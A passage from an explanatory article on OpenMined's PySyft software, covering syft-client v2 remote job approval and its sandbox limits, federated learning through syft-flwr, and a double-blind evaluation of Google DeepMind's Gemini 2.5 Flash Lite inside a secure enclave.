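2. The owner creates a dataset from a mock file and a private file, and names the data scientist as one of its users. The mock file goes to the data scientist through Google Drive, while the private file stays on the owner's machine.
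3. The data scientist writes a script, tests it on the mock file and submits it as a job.
4. The owner reads the script, approves the job and runs it.
5. Both sides synchronise their files, and the data scientist opens the result.

The script for step 3 could look like this, if the file has one number per line:

```python
import json
import syft_client as sc

path = sc.resolve_dataset_file_path("column_a")
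with open(path) as f:
    total = sum(int(line) for line in f)

with open("outputs/result.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump({"sum": total}, f)
```

When the job runs on the owner's machine, `resolve_dataset_file_path` returns the location of the private file, and the result is 6. The owner and the data scientist deal with each other directly, but they do not have to be online at the same time because Google Drive stores the files. The owner also no longer has to maintain a server that accepts connections from outsiders.

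On a single 0.9 server, the owner's approval lets the data scientist run the function, whereas in v2 the owner always runs the job and the data scientist only receives its output. The package's quick-start example has no equivalent of the input and output policies, so the owner has to read the script to see which files it opens. The example also runs the job and shares the output with a single command, with no step for the owner to inspect the 6 first. Two approved scripts could still return 6 and 5.

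An optional background service can approve jobs automatically, for example when they come from listed users and the script matches a stored hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents. This is safer than approving every job, but the owner also has to control any settings the script reads. If a separate file specifies which rows to include, the same approved script can produce both sums.

According to the package page, jobs run in "sandboxed Python virtual environments with controlled access to private data". A virtual environment keeps a job's software packages separate from others on the machine. By itself, it does not stop a script from reading the owner's other files or using the internet, and the page does not explain what other restrictions the sandbox imposes. An owner should therefore review scripts as carefully as in 0.9.

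The software is also changing quickly. PyPI's *recent updates for syft-client* (2026) lists 13 releases on 8 October 2025, and the package had reached version 0.1.112 by 2 April 2026. OpenMined describes the software as production-ready, but the same page lists guides for data owners and data scientists as "coming soon".

### Federated learning returns through syft-flwr

PySyft began with federated learning, which v2 supports through an additional package, syft-flwr. The package connects OpenMined's job system to Flower, a widely used federated learning framework. Flower defines the model and training procedure, while syft-flwr handles job submission and messages between participants.

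OpenMined's *Zero-Setup Federated Learning* demonstrates remote code approval on the Pima diabetes data that Ryffel and colleagues used in 2018, split between two owners. The data scientist sends the same training project to both. Each owner reviews and approves it, then starts training on their own part of the data. The data scientist runs a program that combines the model updates. Approval covers a whole training job, whereas in PySyft 0.2 the data scientist controlled each tensor operation remotely.

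For the SyftBox version, OpenMined advises data owners to check that the training script does not print or export rows of data and that the project uses only trusted libraries. These checks can catch crude attempts to copy the data, but they don't stop model updates from leaking information about it, which was already a problem in 0.2.

The tutorial reports no accuracy for the finished model. Its participants all work in Google Colab, where notebooks run on Google's computers. OpenMined says the raw data never leave the owner's environment, but here that environment belongs to Google. A hospital that must keep its records on its own machines would need to run the owner's software there.

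### Approval by both parties

In all these examples, the data owner can read the data scientist's code. This is a problem if the code or its inputs must also stay secret. For instance, an AI company wants to protect its model, while an outside evaluator wants to hide the test questions so that the company cannot train on them.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe a way to protect both. They ran PySyft, in a version they call v0.10.x, inside a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts data in memory and produces a signed record of the software it runs. Each party can check this record before uploading anything, and PySyft runs the code only after both parties have approved it.

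Google DeepMind supplied its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model for the trial. AVERI, an AI evaluation institute, tested it with unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

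Code review was harder because parts of the code were also secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party hide parts of its code if a tool verifies that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. They could not apply this method fully to Gemini, whose software included proprietary components that AVERI could not inspect. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement.

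Google also provided the cloud computers and the service that verified the enclave's signed record. The protection assumes that the cloud provider does not collude with the hardware manufacturer, and here the provider and the model's developer belonged to the same company. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the design ideally requires. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the verification service increases the trust required and plan to revisit it.

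Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA, the maker of the graphics processor they used, as saying that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work. They identify legal agreements and human code review as the main bottleneck.
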